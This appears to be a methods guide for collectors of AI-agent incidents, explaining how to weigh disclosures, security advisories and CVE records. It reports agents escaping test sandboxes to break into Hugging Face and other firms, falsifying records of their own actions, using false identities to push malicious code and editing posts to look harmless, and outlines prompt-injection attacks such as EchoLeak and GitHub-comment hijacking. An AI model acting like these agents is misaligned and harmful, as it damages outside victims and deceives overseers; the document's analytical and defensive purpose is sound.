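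No team could read all of that in six days, so the reviewers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the transcripts, although about 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. It missed a large amount of data for one draft chart, invented differences between two datasets and, in one case, played down a plainly deceptive act. The reviewers caught these errors and expect there are others. Agents had also falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts, though only in small tests that were easy to spot.

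METR took no payment, but the reviewers used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, when the private version had more than a hundred. The reviewers say that every removal that mattered to their conclusions was marked. They stand by their findings, but admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their judgments in drafting and editing.

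One reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, called the terms extremely restrictive and blamed OpenAI, not the reviewers. The reader wanted the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has in plane crash investigations. METR itself has since called for investigators to be able to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In this case, the investigators spoke with nine researchers but could not run the main model because OpenAI had shut it down.

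I would treat the joint report as good evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but not as evidence of how well OpenAI responded.

### Who went public, and how quickly

OpenAI's disclosure prompted others to look at their own records. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began reviewing its hacking tests on 23 July and had found three break-ins by the next day, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. It told the affected organizations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Claude models had reached the internet from or through an outside partner's test environment and gained unauthorized access to real systems.

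On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, reported that agents had taken unauthorized actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs of its own tests. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece on the case, notes that investigators found no resulting harm.

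| Event | When it happened | Who made it public | Delay from the start of the event | Effect on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI named its models on 21 July | 5 days; 10 days until the public knew the cause | Access to servers, credentials, data and private code |
| Intrusion into OpenAI's research cluster | 13–19 July 2026 | OpenAI, in its talk of 5 August | 23 days | No effect on customers' data, according to OpenAI |
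| Anthropic's three break-ins | Earliest in April 2026 | Anthropic on 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest | Unauthorized access to three organizations' systems |
| AISI's test runs | July 2026 | AISI on 4 August | Under five weeks | No harm found |

The victim published fastest and was the only party in the table that had noticed an outsider's attack on its own systems. Anthropic found its cases by reviewing old transcripts. Without that review, the April break-in might still be missing from every collection.

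The length of these delays depends on which event they are measured from. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* put the time between the agents' escape and OpenAI's discovery of its own role at roughly a week, based on early public reporting. The dates in OpenAI's later report give a delay of 12 days from the agents' return to the internet on 8 July, or 55 days from their first access in May. People compiling incidents should therefore record the dates and calculate the delay from them, so that they can correct the figure when a new document appears.

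### Test conditions and ordinary use

All of these events happened during tests of hacking ability, with some safeguards reduced or switched off. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, compared the three organizations' disclosures in an article that Mondaq republished, and warned against treating the incidents as one kind of failure. OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet and failed. Anthropic's agents had access because of a configuration error. AISI had deliberately allowed access, so its agents did not escape. Better isolation would address OpenAI's problem, but AISI's agents needed clearer limits on what they could do online.

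The tests also put models under unusual pressure. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI reports that, in a test it designed after the incident, the tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when a model runs with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. Wijk and colleagues thought that the filters on OpenAI's public products would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but checking this was outside their scope.

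For these reasons, AISI's 10 runs in 122 are not a failure rate for agents on the market, nor are they comparable with Anthropic's figures. Anthropic counted six runs among the 141,006 it reviewed (quoted in Willison, 2026), or about 0.004 percent, against 8 percent at AISI. AISI counted any unauthorized action in the real world in tests with open internet access, while Anthropic counted break-ins at real organizations, mostly in tests that should have had no internet access. Anthropic's review also looked specifically for signs that models had reached the internet (Chan, 2026), so it could easily have missed other kinds of misconduct.

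Although the intrusion happened during a test, it harmed an outside company, Hugging Face, which had to rebuild servers and replace credentials. A collection of incidents should therefore record setting and harm in separate fields. Leaving out all tests would exclude this case, but including them unmarked would make agents in ordinary use look more dangerous than the evidence supports.

### How much disclosures usually leave out

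The Hugging Face case is far better documented than most. For its ledger of 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026, Manifold checked what each disclosure revealed. IT Brew reports that the median time from the first action in an incident to the company's disclosure was 70 days. Only 24 percent of the incidents (about 14) came with a full account of the root cause, and 12 percent (about 7) with the exact model and version. Manifold also found that 92 percent of what it calls core details of an agent's setup, such as its instructions and reasoning settings, were not fully public.

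The general picture is believable and fits AIR's many "unknown" entries, but the exact percentages are less reliable. Someone at Manifold had to decide when a root cause was "fully" disclosed, and IT Brew's article doesn't explain the test or say whether a second person checked the answers. Manifold also sells security for AI agents, so it benefits if companies seem secretive. Even the Hugging Face case might not count as disclosing the model and version, because OpenAI has never given the main model a public name. OpenAI calls it a "pre-release model", an "internal-only research prototype" and "Internal Model 1" in its posts, and it appears as "HPIM" in the joint report, so a careless collector could count one model as four.

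The median delay of 70 days covers only incidents that became public. It leaves out those that companies have not disclosed, including recent ones that will come out only after a long delay. Companies also publish in batches. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in a single post, so a ledger that counts them separately records three delays from one decision to publish. The starting point is again a matter of judgment. The delay in the Hugging Face case was 5 days if counted from the break-in, or 51 if counted from the agents' first access to the internet.

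A longer delay before public disclosure can be justified. Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity-checking company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days "might as well be two years", but accepted that a company may need time to fix the vulnerability first. Jack Nelson, head of security at the software company Ivanti, suggested that companies may need to warn the people using a product before they tell the public. A late public report can therefore follow an early private warning, but readers can tell only if the disclosure gives both dates.

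### Official reports that the public may never see

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. Pustozerova and colleagues give 2 August 2026 as the date from which it applies, but the EU has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. These include the duties to keep logs, so a provider may have to report an incident before the law requires it to keep the records that would explain it.

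Commitment 9 of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets out how developers of the most powerful ones should report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. Providers that build a system on their own general-purpose model also report to the AI Office instead of to national authorities. Even someone who obtained all of one national authority's reports would miss these.

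None of these routes gives researchers a public file to search, and neither do the two state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. A lack of official reports on a company's agents therefore doesn't indicate how often they fail.

The US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices on 16 October 2026. The practices define a control incident as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits of its task or of human oversight, and that neither its operator nor an adversary directed. According to Eurasia Review, the practices are aimed mainly at training and testing. They recommend that organizations notify those affected, preserve evidence, share appropriate information and check containment before resuming work.

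The definition is useful to collectors because it does not require harm. The Hugging Face intrusion fits it, and so do AISI's runs if the actions were significant enough, even though nobody found any damage from them. EchoLeak does not fit, because an adversary supplies the instructions in that attack. The practices create no legal duty to report, and the industry's proposed exchange is also voluntary. Axios describes that proposal as a framework for cyber incidents, so an agent that deletes its own user's files might fall outside it.

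### A checklist for reading a disclosure

- Save a copy on the day you find it and look again a few weeks later. Keep each dated update as a separate version.
- For every claim, work out whether the author could have known it from its own records. Hugging Face could see which servers the intruder had entered, but not whose agent it was.
- Record actions and motives in different fields, and note who inferred the motive.
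- Write down when the event began, when someone noticed, when the victims heard and when the public did. Leave a date blank if nobody has given it.
- Read denials word by word. "No evidence of" is weaker than "verified", and a statement about customers' data does not cover the company's own systems.
- Look for the model and version, the agent's instructions, its tools and permissions, and any safeguards that were off. If the company has withheld one of these, enter "withheld", which is more informative than "unknown".
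- Before copying a rate, find out what it is a share of and what the organization was looking for.
- If there is an outside review, find out who chose the period and the data, who could remove text and who paid.
- Check whether the agent could have altered the records. AISI's agent edited its earlier public posts to look harmless, according to the law firm's article on Mondaq.
- Look for a detail that appears in two organizations' own records, such as the same stolen credential. Two reports that rely on one company's logs count as one source.

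## Searching security advisories and researchers' reports

Outside researchers who find a security flaw in an AI agent usually follow a routine called coordinated disclosure. They report the flaw privately to the vendor, the company that makes the product. The vendor confirms and fixes the flaw and publishes a security advisory, and the researchers then publish a fuller account. This keeps attackers from learning of the flaw while users are still exposed. It also means that a collector finds no public trace of the flaw for months, and then finds two documents published on the same day by people who have already been in contact.

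The EchoLeak attack became public about five months after it was built. According to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak*, Aim Security got the attack working against Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft's Security Response Center. Microsoft reserved the identifier CVE-2025-32711 on 9 April, according to the copy of the record at GCVE (2025), a European vulnerability database. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft tried a first fix in April but found further problems in May, and that Aim held back its research until Microsoft had solved them. Microsoft completed the fix on its own servers in May, and both companies went public on 11 June.

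*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the researchers' own account. It is now dated 31 May, eleven days before the disclosure. A collector who copied that date would wrongly conclude that Aim had published before Microsoft was ready.

### Vendor bulletins, GitHub advisories and researchers' posts

A vendor's bulletin is often very short, especially for a cloud service. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) describes a later Copilot flaw in one sentence: an attacker without authorization could use command injection to obtain information over a network. The other fields give the type of weakness, a severity rating, and whether anyone had exploited the flaw or made it public ("No" to both). Microsoft adds that it has already fixed the flaw, that customers don't need to do anything, and that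 it issued the identifier for transparency. The bulletin doesn't explain what Copilot did, which data it could have leaked or how Microsoft looked for victims.

Outsiders can check some of this for software that users install, because they can run both the old and new versions. They can't do this for Copilot, because the flawed version disappeared when Microsoft changed its servers.

On GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, a project's maintainers (the people who look after its code) write an advisory in the project's repository and can ask GitHub for a CVE identifier. GitHub also runs a central database of "reviewed" and "unreviewed" entries. Its staff check the reviewed entries and link them to a software package, so that the package's users can receive automatic warnings, but they can review an entry without anyone having repeated the attack. GitHub imports the unreviewed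 entries automatically from the NVD.

An imported entry adds little to the original notice, as EchoLeak shows. The Russian site exploitDog copies Microsoft's notice in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) and links to entries in the NVD and GitHub's database. Both of those entries repeat Microsoft's one-sentence description word for word, so a collector who found all three would still have only Microsoft's statement.

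An advisory's claim that a flaw is fixed also needs checking. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) examined 41 repairs to MCP servers, the programs that give agents access to tools and data, and found that 4 left the flaw exploitable. One server, Markdownify, converts web pages to plain text, and an attacker could make it fetch pages from a private network. Its maintainer added a check on addresses, but a user soon pointed out that known ways around the check still worked.

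Researchers' posts usually contain what the bulletins omit, including the method, the dates and the vendor's replies, but they are also advertising. In his account, Ravia promotes Aim's product for blocking such attacks and calls EchoLeak the first practical attack on an application of this kind that criminals could use. Further down, he narrows the claim to attacks that need no particular behavior from the user and put no tight limits on the stolen data. He also writes that the attack completely compromised the "integrity" of Copilot's data, but EchoLeak threatened the data's confidentiality. In security, integrity means protection against unauthorized changes, and Microsoft rated the effect on integrity as low.

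A report's test setup matters as much as its wording. In July 2025 the security company Zenity showed that an email could make an agent send customer records to an attacker. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) explains that Zenity had built a replica of an agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had created with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. The demonstration is evidence that agents built this way can leak data, but not that McKinsey's agent did. The article calls Zenity's report sobering, though it says that many security researchers' reports are overhyped.

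### EchoLeak in three accounts

| Question | Ravia, for the researchers | Microsoft's notice, in exploitDog's copy | Reddy and Gujral's later paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the attack work? | Yes, with a working attack and each step explained | Yes, in one sentence without a method | Yes, relying on Aim's account |
| Who was exposed? | Very likely any organization that used Copilot | No number | No number, though over 10,000 businesses used Copilot by mid-2024 |
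| Did anyone exploit it? | Aim knew of no affected customers and cites Microsoft's confirmation that there were none | "Exploited: No" | No, citing press reports of Microsoft's statement |

The evidence that the attack could work is strong. Aim built it, and Microsoft, which had reason to reject a false report, accepted the flaw and spent months fixing it. How reliably the attack worked is less clear. Copilot had to pick up the malicious email while answering a user's question, and Ravia reports that this happened for questions on various topics but gives no success rate.

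The evidence that nobody exploited the flaw is weaker than the number of sources suggests. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported no exploitation in the wild, but took this from Microsoft's notice. Ravia and the later paper also rely on Microsoft, directly or through the press. The US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "Exploitation: none" in the CVE record on 14 June without giving a basis. Microsoft is probably right, since it holds the server logs, but its notice does not explain how it searched them. A collector should therefore write "no known exploitation, according to Microsoft" and count these reports as one source.

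The word "affected" can mean either vulnerable or attacked. In a CVE record, an affected product is one that contains the flaw. When Ravia writes that no customers were affected, he means that nobody attacked them, and in the sentence before he tells readers that their organization was very likely at risk. Someone who combined the CVE record with a count of Copilot's customers could easily produce thousands of "affected companies" that had lost nothing.

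Reddy and Gujral's paper has a useful timeline and discussion of defenses, but it overstates the event in places. They describe the flaw as the first known case of someone weaponizing prompt injection to cause "concrete data exfiltration" in a product in use, although the only known attack was the researchers' own. They also write that Microsoft issued emergency patches, but their timeline shows about four months between the private report and the completed fix. When a later paper differs from the original documents, the collection should follow the originals.

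### Flaws and failures without an advisory

Some vendors pay for a vulnerability report but don't publish an advisory. In 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, working with two researchers from Johns Hopkins University, disclosed that comments on GitHub could hijack three agents that work on code there. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub Copilot Agent. In each case the researchers obtained access keys or tokens. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that Anthropic paid $100, GitHub $500 and Google an undisclosed sum, and that none of them published an advisory or assigned a CVE identifier.

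Guan objected, in an interview with The Register that ThreatCluster republished, that some users had set their systems to keep running a vulnerable version and might never find out. These articles all rely on Guan's account of how the attack worked, so they count as one source on that point. The payments are some evidence that the vendors took his reports seriously, and anyone can search for the missing advisories.

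Vendors also reject reports because they regard the behavior as expected, or as a risk that the user has accepted. *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, by the security company Tenable, reports that a file's name could carry instructions to GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant. The vendor answered that this isn't a security issue because it should be prevented by Workspace Trust, a setting in which users declare whether they trust the files in a project. But people often open a stranger's project to find out what is in it.

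Tenable had to persist to get even that answer. It first wrote to GitHub on 9 July 2025, but GitHub insisted on reports through a platform that Tenable could not use. On 6 August, after GitHub had made the assistant's code public with different instructions for reporting flaws, Tenable finally reached a team at Microsoft, GitHub's owner, that opened a case. A less patient researcher might have given up, leaving no public record of the flaw.

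According to the security firm TecnetOne, Microsoft likewise told the engineer John Russell that four problems he had reported in Copilot did not meet its criteria for a vulnerability. One was that prompt injection could expose the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Microsoft did accept EchoLeak as a vulnerability, though it was also a prompt injection, probably because it would have given a stranger a customer's private data, while a leaked system prompt may contain nothing secret. Microsoft's criteria therefore seem to depend on what an attacker gains, and a count of its advisories leaves out successful prompt injections that gain the attacker too little.

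These judgments can change, and they differ between flaws in the same product. Pustozerova and colleagues list a flaw in GitHub Copilot that did receive an identifier, CVE-2025-53773. A collector should save the vendor's stated reason for each rejection and the reporting policy that applied at the time. If the vendor later accepts a similar report, the earlier rejection may be worth reviewing.

Unannounced fixes are the hardest gap to measure. A cloud provider can change its service without telling customers, who have no update to install that would alert them. Researchers sometimes notice only because an old attack stops working. Microsoft notes in a post on manipulated AI assistants that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviors. Without a dated notice for each, an outsider can't tell when the protection was added or who was exposed before then.

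Security advisories don't cover agent errors that involve no attacker, such as the Replit deletion. These errors often have no obvious flaw that could be given an identifier, so a collector has to look for them in other kinds of source.

### Reports that machines write

Advisories start as reports of flaws, and AI systems now find some of those flaws or write some of the reports. *Copilot or Culprit* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) classified 120,918 bug reports to 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026. The share with visible AI involvement rose from 0.7 percent in 2024 to 8.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Most of these reports came from people who had hit a problem and used AI to diagnose or describe it. Reports of bugs that AI had discovered were rarer but grew much faster, from 23 in 2025 to 372 in the first nine months of 2026.

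The early complaints were about reports that sounded plausible but were nonsense. In January 2026 curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for vulnerability reports after the share that its maintainers could confirm fell below 5 percent. Liu and colleagues report that Google and HackerOne, a platform for such payments, also suspended some of their submission channels. By April, the confirmed share of curl's reports had recovered to around 16 percent, and in October a curl maintainer described the problem as "high volume, high quality".

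Ending the payments may have discouraged people who submitted rubbish for money, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Across the 101 projects, the share of AI-involved reports that were valid rose by about 5 percentage points a quarter, counting only reports that had a verdict from maintainers. But the share without a clear verdict also grew, from 43 percent in 2024 to 52 percent in 2026, so some of the improvement could reverse as maintainers work through the backlog.

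Liu and colleagues' most important finding for a collector is that AI-involved reports look more thorough than others but are no more likely to be true. They rated 51 percent of AI-involved reports as highly complete, against 34 percent of the others, but found no significant difference in how often maintainers confirmed them. Completeness is still a good sign, since across all reports with a verdict, maintainers confirmed 60 percent of the highly complete ones and 38 percent of the least complete. Using AI to write a report made no measurable difference to its validity, but using AI to reproduce the fault was associated with about twice the odds of a valid report. This may partly reflect more careful reporters. AI-generated sample code also deserves suspicion, since maintainers rejected 24 percent of the AI-generated material meant to reproduce a fault, compared with 5 percent of other such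 material.

The study covers only ordinary bugs in public discussions, so it misses confidential vulnerability reports like those that overwhelmed curl. It also counts AI involvement only where the discussion reveals it or a maintainer suspects it, so the true share is probably higher.

Maintainers have responded partly by using AI themselves. AI was involved in 0.07 percent of their replies in 2024 and 3.4 percent in 2026. Liu and colleagues recommend that maintainers screen for common errors before investigating further, and that a named person check and take responsibility for every machine-generated claim. They followed their own advice in reporting 53 bugs that AI had found, and maintainers had accepted 37 of the reports by the time of writing. This is encouraging, but researchers testing their own advice are likely to take more care than most people who report bugs.

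### What a large number of advisories means

The number of advisories for a product is a poor measure of its safety. A product may have hundreds because it is badly built, because it is popular with researchers, or because its maintainers publish flaws that others would fix silently. GCVE's scorecard for Microsoft covers 4,921 CVE records from 180 days, for all its products, whereas the three agents that Guan hijacked had no advisory for his attack. This doesn't show that those agents were safer. AI tools that find flaws will raise the counts further, even if the software is no worse than before.

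Smaller projects, by contrast, publish few advisories. Shi and colleagues found only 25 security advisories across 100 popular MCP server projects, all for flaws already in the NVD. The projects' issue trackers contained another 18 valid flaws, so about a third of the study's 53 flaws had no CVE identifier. A project may have no advisories simply because nobody there writes them.

How maintainers handle the flaws gives a better idea of the danger. In the same study, maintainers took an average of 37 days to fix a flaw after the first public report, and unfixed flaws had been public for an average of 92 days. Users were exposed to flaws that anyone could read about, which coordinated disclosure is supposed to prevent. A project with twenty advisories and prompt fixes may be safer than one with a single flaw that has been open for three months.

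### How to search

A good search starts with the vendors' own bulletins. Microsoft offers its notices in a machine-readable form, such as the file for *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, so a script can collect every notice for a product. The search then moves to GitHub's central database and the advisory page of each relevant project, and ends with researchers' blogs, where rejected reports turn up.

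Searching by product name as well as by type of attack finds flaws that attack terms alone can miss. Microsoft's description of EchoLeak uses the phrase "Ai command injection" but not "prompt injection" or "agent", so a search for either of those terms would miss one of the best-known agent flaws. Broad terms, by contrast, return too many results. When Shi and colleagues searched the NVD for "MCP", only 35 of the 116 results concerned flaws in open-source MCP servers. Merging records by title would combine different flaws, because EchoLeak and the two Copilot flaws from 2026 are all titled "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability".

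Sites that repackage advisories can contain errors, so they are useful only as leads. EIP's *CVE-2025-32711* lists four "public exploits" for EchoLeak, but its summary of one describes tools for detecting and blocking the attack. vuln.today's *CVE-2025-32711* recommends workarounds "pending patch", although Microsoft had fixed the flaw before announcing it.

For each flaw, save a copy of the page and record:

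- every identifier, including GitHub's own, which begins with GHSA
- the dates of the private report, the fix and the publication
- who found the flaw, and what they or their employer sell
- the product and version, or "cloud service" if there is no version
- whether the test ran on the real product, a replica or a simulation
- the vendor's response, including any reason for rejecting the report
- the exact wording about exploitation, who wrote it and when

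The last item helps to prevent the most damaging mistake in using these sources, which is to read "exploitable" as "exploited". The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data* (2024), an entry in its automated monitor, is about earlier Copilot flaws that researchers had found. The software's explanation for its label refers to a "realized" attack, but the summary mentions only what attackers could have done. Pustozerova and colleagues note that there is extensive research on attacks against AI but few documented cases in operation, partly because criminals find phishing and stolen passwords cheaper. The collection should list a flaw as a flaw, not as an attack, unless there is specific evidence that someone exploited it.

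| Evidence | Example | Record as |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor describes what an attacker could do | Microsoft's notice on EchoLeak | Vulnerability |
| Researchers attack the real product | Aim's attack on Copilot | Proof of concept |
| Researchers attack a copy | Zenity's replica of McKinsey's agent | Proof of concept on a replica |
| Someone posts code and calls it an exploit | The four entries on EIP's page | Nothing new until someone has read the code |
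| A company observes attempts in ordinary use | Microsoft's findings on "Summarize with AI" buttons | Attack or attempt in use, harm unknown |
| A victim, vendor or investigator documents a loss | None known for EchoLeak | Realized harm |

Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts that 31 companies had hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking a button gives the user's AI assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Real businesses are using this prompt injection on real users, so it is more than a proof of concept. But Microsoft didn't count the assistants that obeyed the prompts or the people who received worse advice as a result, so a collection should leave the harm field at "unknown" until someone documents either.

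## Searching CVE records

The CVE list is easier to search than vendors' bulletins and researchers' blogs, because anyone can download all of it. By January 2026 it had more than 300,000 published records, according to *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), an analysis by the security company runZero. Each record describes a flaw, so a collector looking for incidents still has to find out whether anyone exploited it.

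### Who assigns an identifier

Nearly 500 organizations, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), assign CVE identifiers. Many are software makers that assign them for their own products. Others are open-source foundations, security researchers, national response teams or companies that run bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws).

The CNA whose area of responsibility best fits a product, usually its maker, gets the first chance to assign an identifier. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on 25 August, limit how far a maker can use this to keep its flaws off the list. If a flaw is already public and the maker refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a root (an organization that supervises a group of CNAs) must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it is, the root must get another CNA to assign an identifier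 within a further 72 hours. When a maker has no CNA of its own, MITRE typically assigns the identifier as the "CNA of last resort".

The vendors that paid Aonan Guan for hijacking their coding agents assigned no CVE identifiers, but they couldn't have blocked them on their own, because someone could have taken the attack to a CVE root once it was public. A missing record may mean that nobody did, or that the root agreed with the vendor, and a collector can seldom tell which.

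The maker has more control while a flaw is still secret. If the maker decides there is no vulnerability, the researcher has to start a formal dispute. The August version of the rules now requires a CNA to offer a way to request an identifier without terms that would interfere with publishing the record. A CNA that doesn't loses its right of first refusal. This could help researchers who can reach a vendor only through a bounty program with secrecy terms.

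### What a record contains

A CVE record must name at least one product that is or may be affected, and give the type or cause of the flaw. It also needs an English description and at least one public reference other than the record itself. The CVE rules recommend listing the fixed versions. They don't require a severity score or any information about attacks or victims, so a complete record can still leave out most of what a collector of incidents wants.

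A CVE record must not be the only place where a flaw first becomes public, so its required reference should lead to an advisory, a bug report or a researcher's post, which usually has more detail.

Records also have labels that affect whether a collector should count them. NVD's *Vulnerability Status* defines the labels "reserved", "published" and "rejected" below, and the two tags come from the CVE Program's rules.

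| Label | Meaning | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved | A CNA or researcher has set the number aside, but the details are not public | Note the number and check again later; the NVD doesn't include it |
| Published | A CNA has published the record | Read it before counting it |
| Rejected | The identifier is invalid, for example because it is a duplicate | Exclude it, and look for the record that replaces it |
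| Disputed (a tag) | Someone disagrees that there is a vulnerability, or with the record's content | Keep it, together with the explanation that the rules require |
| Exclusively hosted service (a tag) | All known affected products run only as hosted services | Keep it, and don't expect a version number |

Rejections and disputes are uncommon. RunZero examined 40,480 records numbered for 2025 and found that CNAs had rejected 1,648 of them, including 1,545 that they had never published. Only 120 had the disputed tag. With so few, a collector can read every disputed record on an agent product. These disputes may be about whether the agent's behavior is a flaw at all.

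The year in a CVE identifier isn't a reliable date. It can be the year someone first made the flaw public, the year a CNA reserved the number, or the year it published the record. A CNA may assign a number in December and publish the record in January. The official record gives the exact time of each step. The reservation time is of limited use because the delay before publication varies. EchoLeak's record was published two months after its number was reserved, while CVE Program's *CVE-2025-68205* (2025), a record for a flaw in Linux, was published after seven minutes.

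### What the NVD adds, and what it stopped adding

The NVD copies records from the CVE list, and its analysts then "enrich" them. NVD's *CVE FAQs* lists the additions as labels for the references, a CVSS score, a standard code for the type of weakness (CWE) and standard product names (CPE). The product names let a security team's software match a new flaw to the programs the team has installed.

Until this year, NIST, the agency that runs the NVD, aimed to enrich every record. It gave up that goal because submissions rose by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). Its staff enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind.

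Since 15 April 2026, NIST has given priority to three groups of records. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* lists them as records of flaws that CISA knows attackers have exploited, flaws in software the US federal government uses, and flaws in "critical software" as defined by a 2021 executive order. The order's categories include operating systems, web browsers and remote access tools, but not AI agents. An agent could qualify if a federal agency uses it, but many small MCP servers probably won't.

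NIST made three other changes:

- It no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the CNA has supplied one. Harold Booth of NIST said that the NVD would still do so if the CNA's score doesn't seem to fit the flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).
- It reanalyzes a record that has changed since enrichment only if it knows that the change matters.
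- It moved the backlog of unenriched records from before 1 March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled".

Anyone can ask NIST by email to enrich a particular record, but NIST promises to do so only as resources allow.

These changes make some common searches unreliable. A search by standard product name will miss records that lack one, and a search for scores of 9 or above will miss severe flaws that nobody has scored. The Linux flaw mentioned above is one of these unscored flaws. Half a year after publication, NVD's *CVE-2025-68205 Detail* (2025) has the note "NVD assessment not yet provided" where the score should be.

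It is safer to search the descriptions in the CVE list for the names of products and their makers, and to treat a missing score as unknown, not low. The status shown as "Not Scheduled" on the NVD's website is "Deferred" in its API, so a script that searches the API for the website's label will find nothing.

The change also affects statistics. A chart of the NVD's severity scores that spans April 2026 mixes two policies, so a jump in that month may come from the policy change rather than the flaws themselves. Because NIST gives priority to flaws that attackers have exploited, the enriched records now overrepresent them, and the exploited share of agent flaws will be too high if it is calculated from those records alone.

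### Two searches for "MCP"

Two research teams searched for flaws in MCP software at almost the same time and got very different totals. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) draws on a search of the CVE list for records from January 2025 to February 2026. Shi and colleagues searched the NVD in February 2026 and then the GitHub pages of 100 popular MCP servers.

| Step | He and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
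|---|---|---|
| Search term | "MCP" or "Model Context Protocol" | "MCP" |
| Records found | 119 | 116 |
| After removing duplicates and records marked reserved or rejected | 108 | Not a separate step |
| After removing other meanings of "MCP" | 36 | Not a separate step |
| After requiring a specific MCP product or component | 28 | Not a separate step |
| After removing incomplete or unconfirmed records | 24 | Not a separate step |
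| Flaws in MCP servers | 11 | 35 |
| Added from issue trackers | None | 18 |

Much of the filtering was necessary because "MCP" is also an abbreviation in chip packaging, industrial control systems and healthcare. Two thirds of He and colleagues' 108 valid records failed their test for whether it meant Model Context Protocol.

The 11 and the 35 both count only flaws in servers, so a difference in scope doesn't explain the gap. In addition to the 11, He and colleagues kept 8 flaws in MCP clients (the programs that connect an agent to a server) and 5 in software development kits (SDKs), which programmers use to build clients and servers. Their total of 24 is still lower than the 35 that Shi and colleagues found in open-source servers alone.

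The most likely cause is He and colleagues' test for the meaning of "MCP", which kept a record only if its description explicitly mentioned MCP in the context of AI or language models. A description that names a package and an ordinary injection flaw, without mentioning AI, could fail that test. Their later steps removed only 12 records, so even if all 12 were server flaws, adding them back would bring their count of server flaws to 23. At least 12 of Shi and colleagues' 35 must therefore have dropped out earlier, unless the two teams differed on what a server is. They may well have, since a program can be both a client and a server.

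He and colleagues had two researchers review a sample of 30 exclusions. The researchers found all 30 appropriate, but the paper also gives their agreement as 96.7 percent, which would mean they disagreed on one. If the excluded records had included a dozen real server flaws, a random sample of 30 should have contained several. However, the reviewers may have checked only whether each exclusion followed the rule, which would not have shown whether the rule was too strict.

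Reviewing the excluded records also can't find records that were wrongly included. One of the 11 "servers" is CVE-2025-68205, the Linux flaw whose record appeared seven minutes after its reservation. The flaw is a programmer's copying mistake that could cause a crash in a sound driver called nvhdmi-mcp, and it has nothing to do with the Model Context Protocol. He and colleagues mention Linux drivers as a source of false matches. In their table, the driver is the only record that has the type "Other" and none of their three root causes. Records that fit none of the categories are a good place to look for mistakes.

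He and colleagues write that they kept all the high-severity cases known from public advisories, but their dataset lacks two critical flaws that their own paper discusses, CVE-2025-6514 in mcp-remote and CVE-2025-49596 in MCP Inspector. It also lacks CVE-2025-5276, the Markdownify flaw that Shi and colleagues use as their main example.

For these reasons, 35 is the better estimate of how many open-source server flaws had a CVE record by February 2026, and 11 is too low. To their credit, He and colleagues printed all 24 identifiers, so outsiders can find these errors. They don't claim that the list is complete, and they maintain a longer version.

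Even 35 leaves out many known flaws, since about a third of those in Shi and colleagues' study came only from issue trackers. The real share is probably larger, because the NVD search covered every project while the issue tracker search covered only 100. But a few of the 18 flaws found only in issue trackers may have a CVE record that never uses the abbreviation "MCP".

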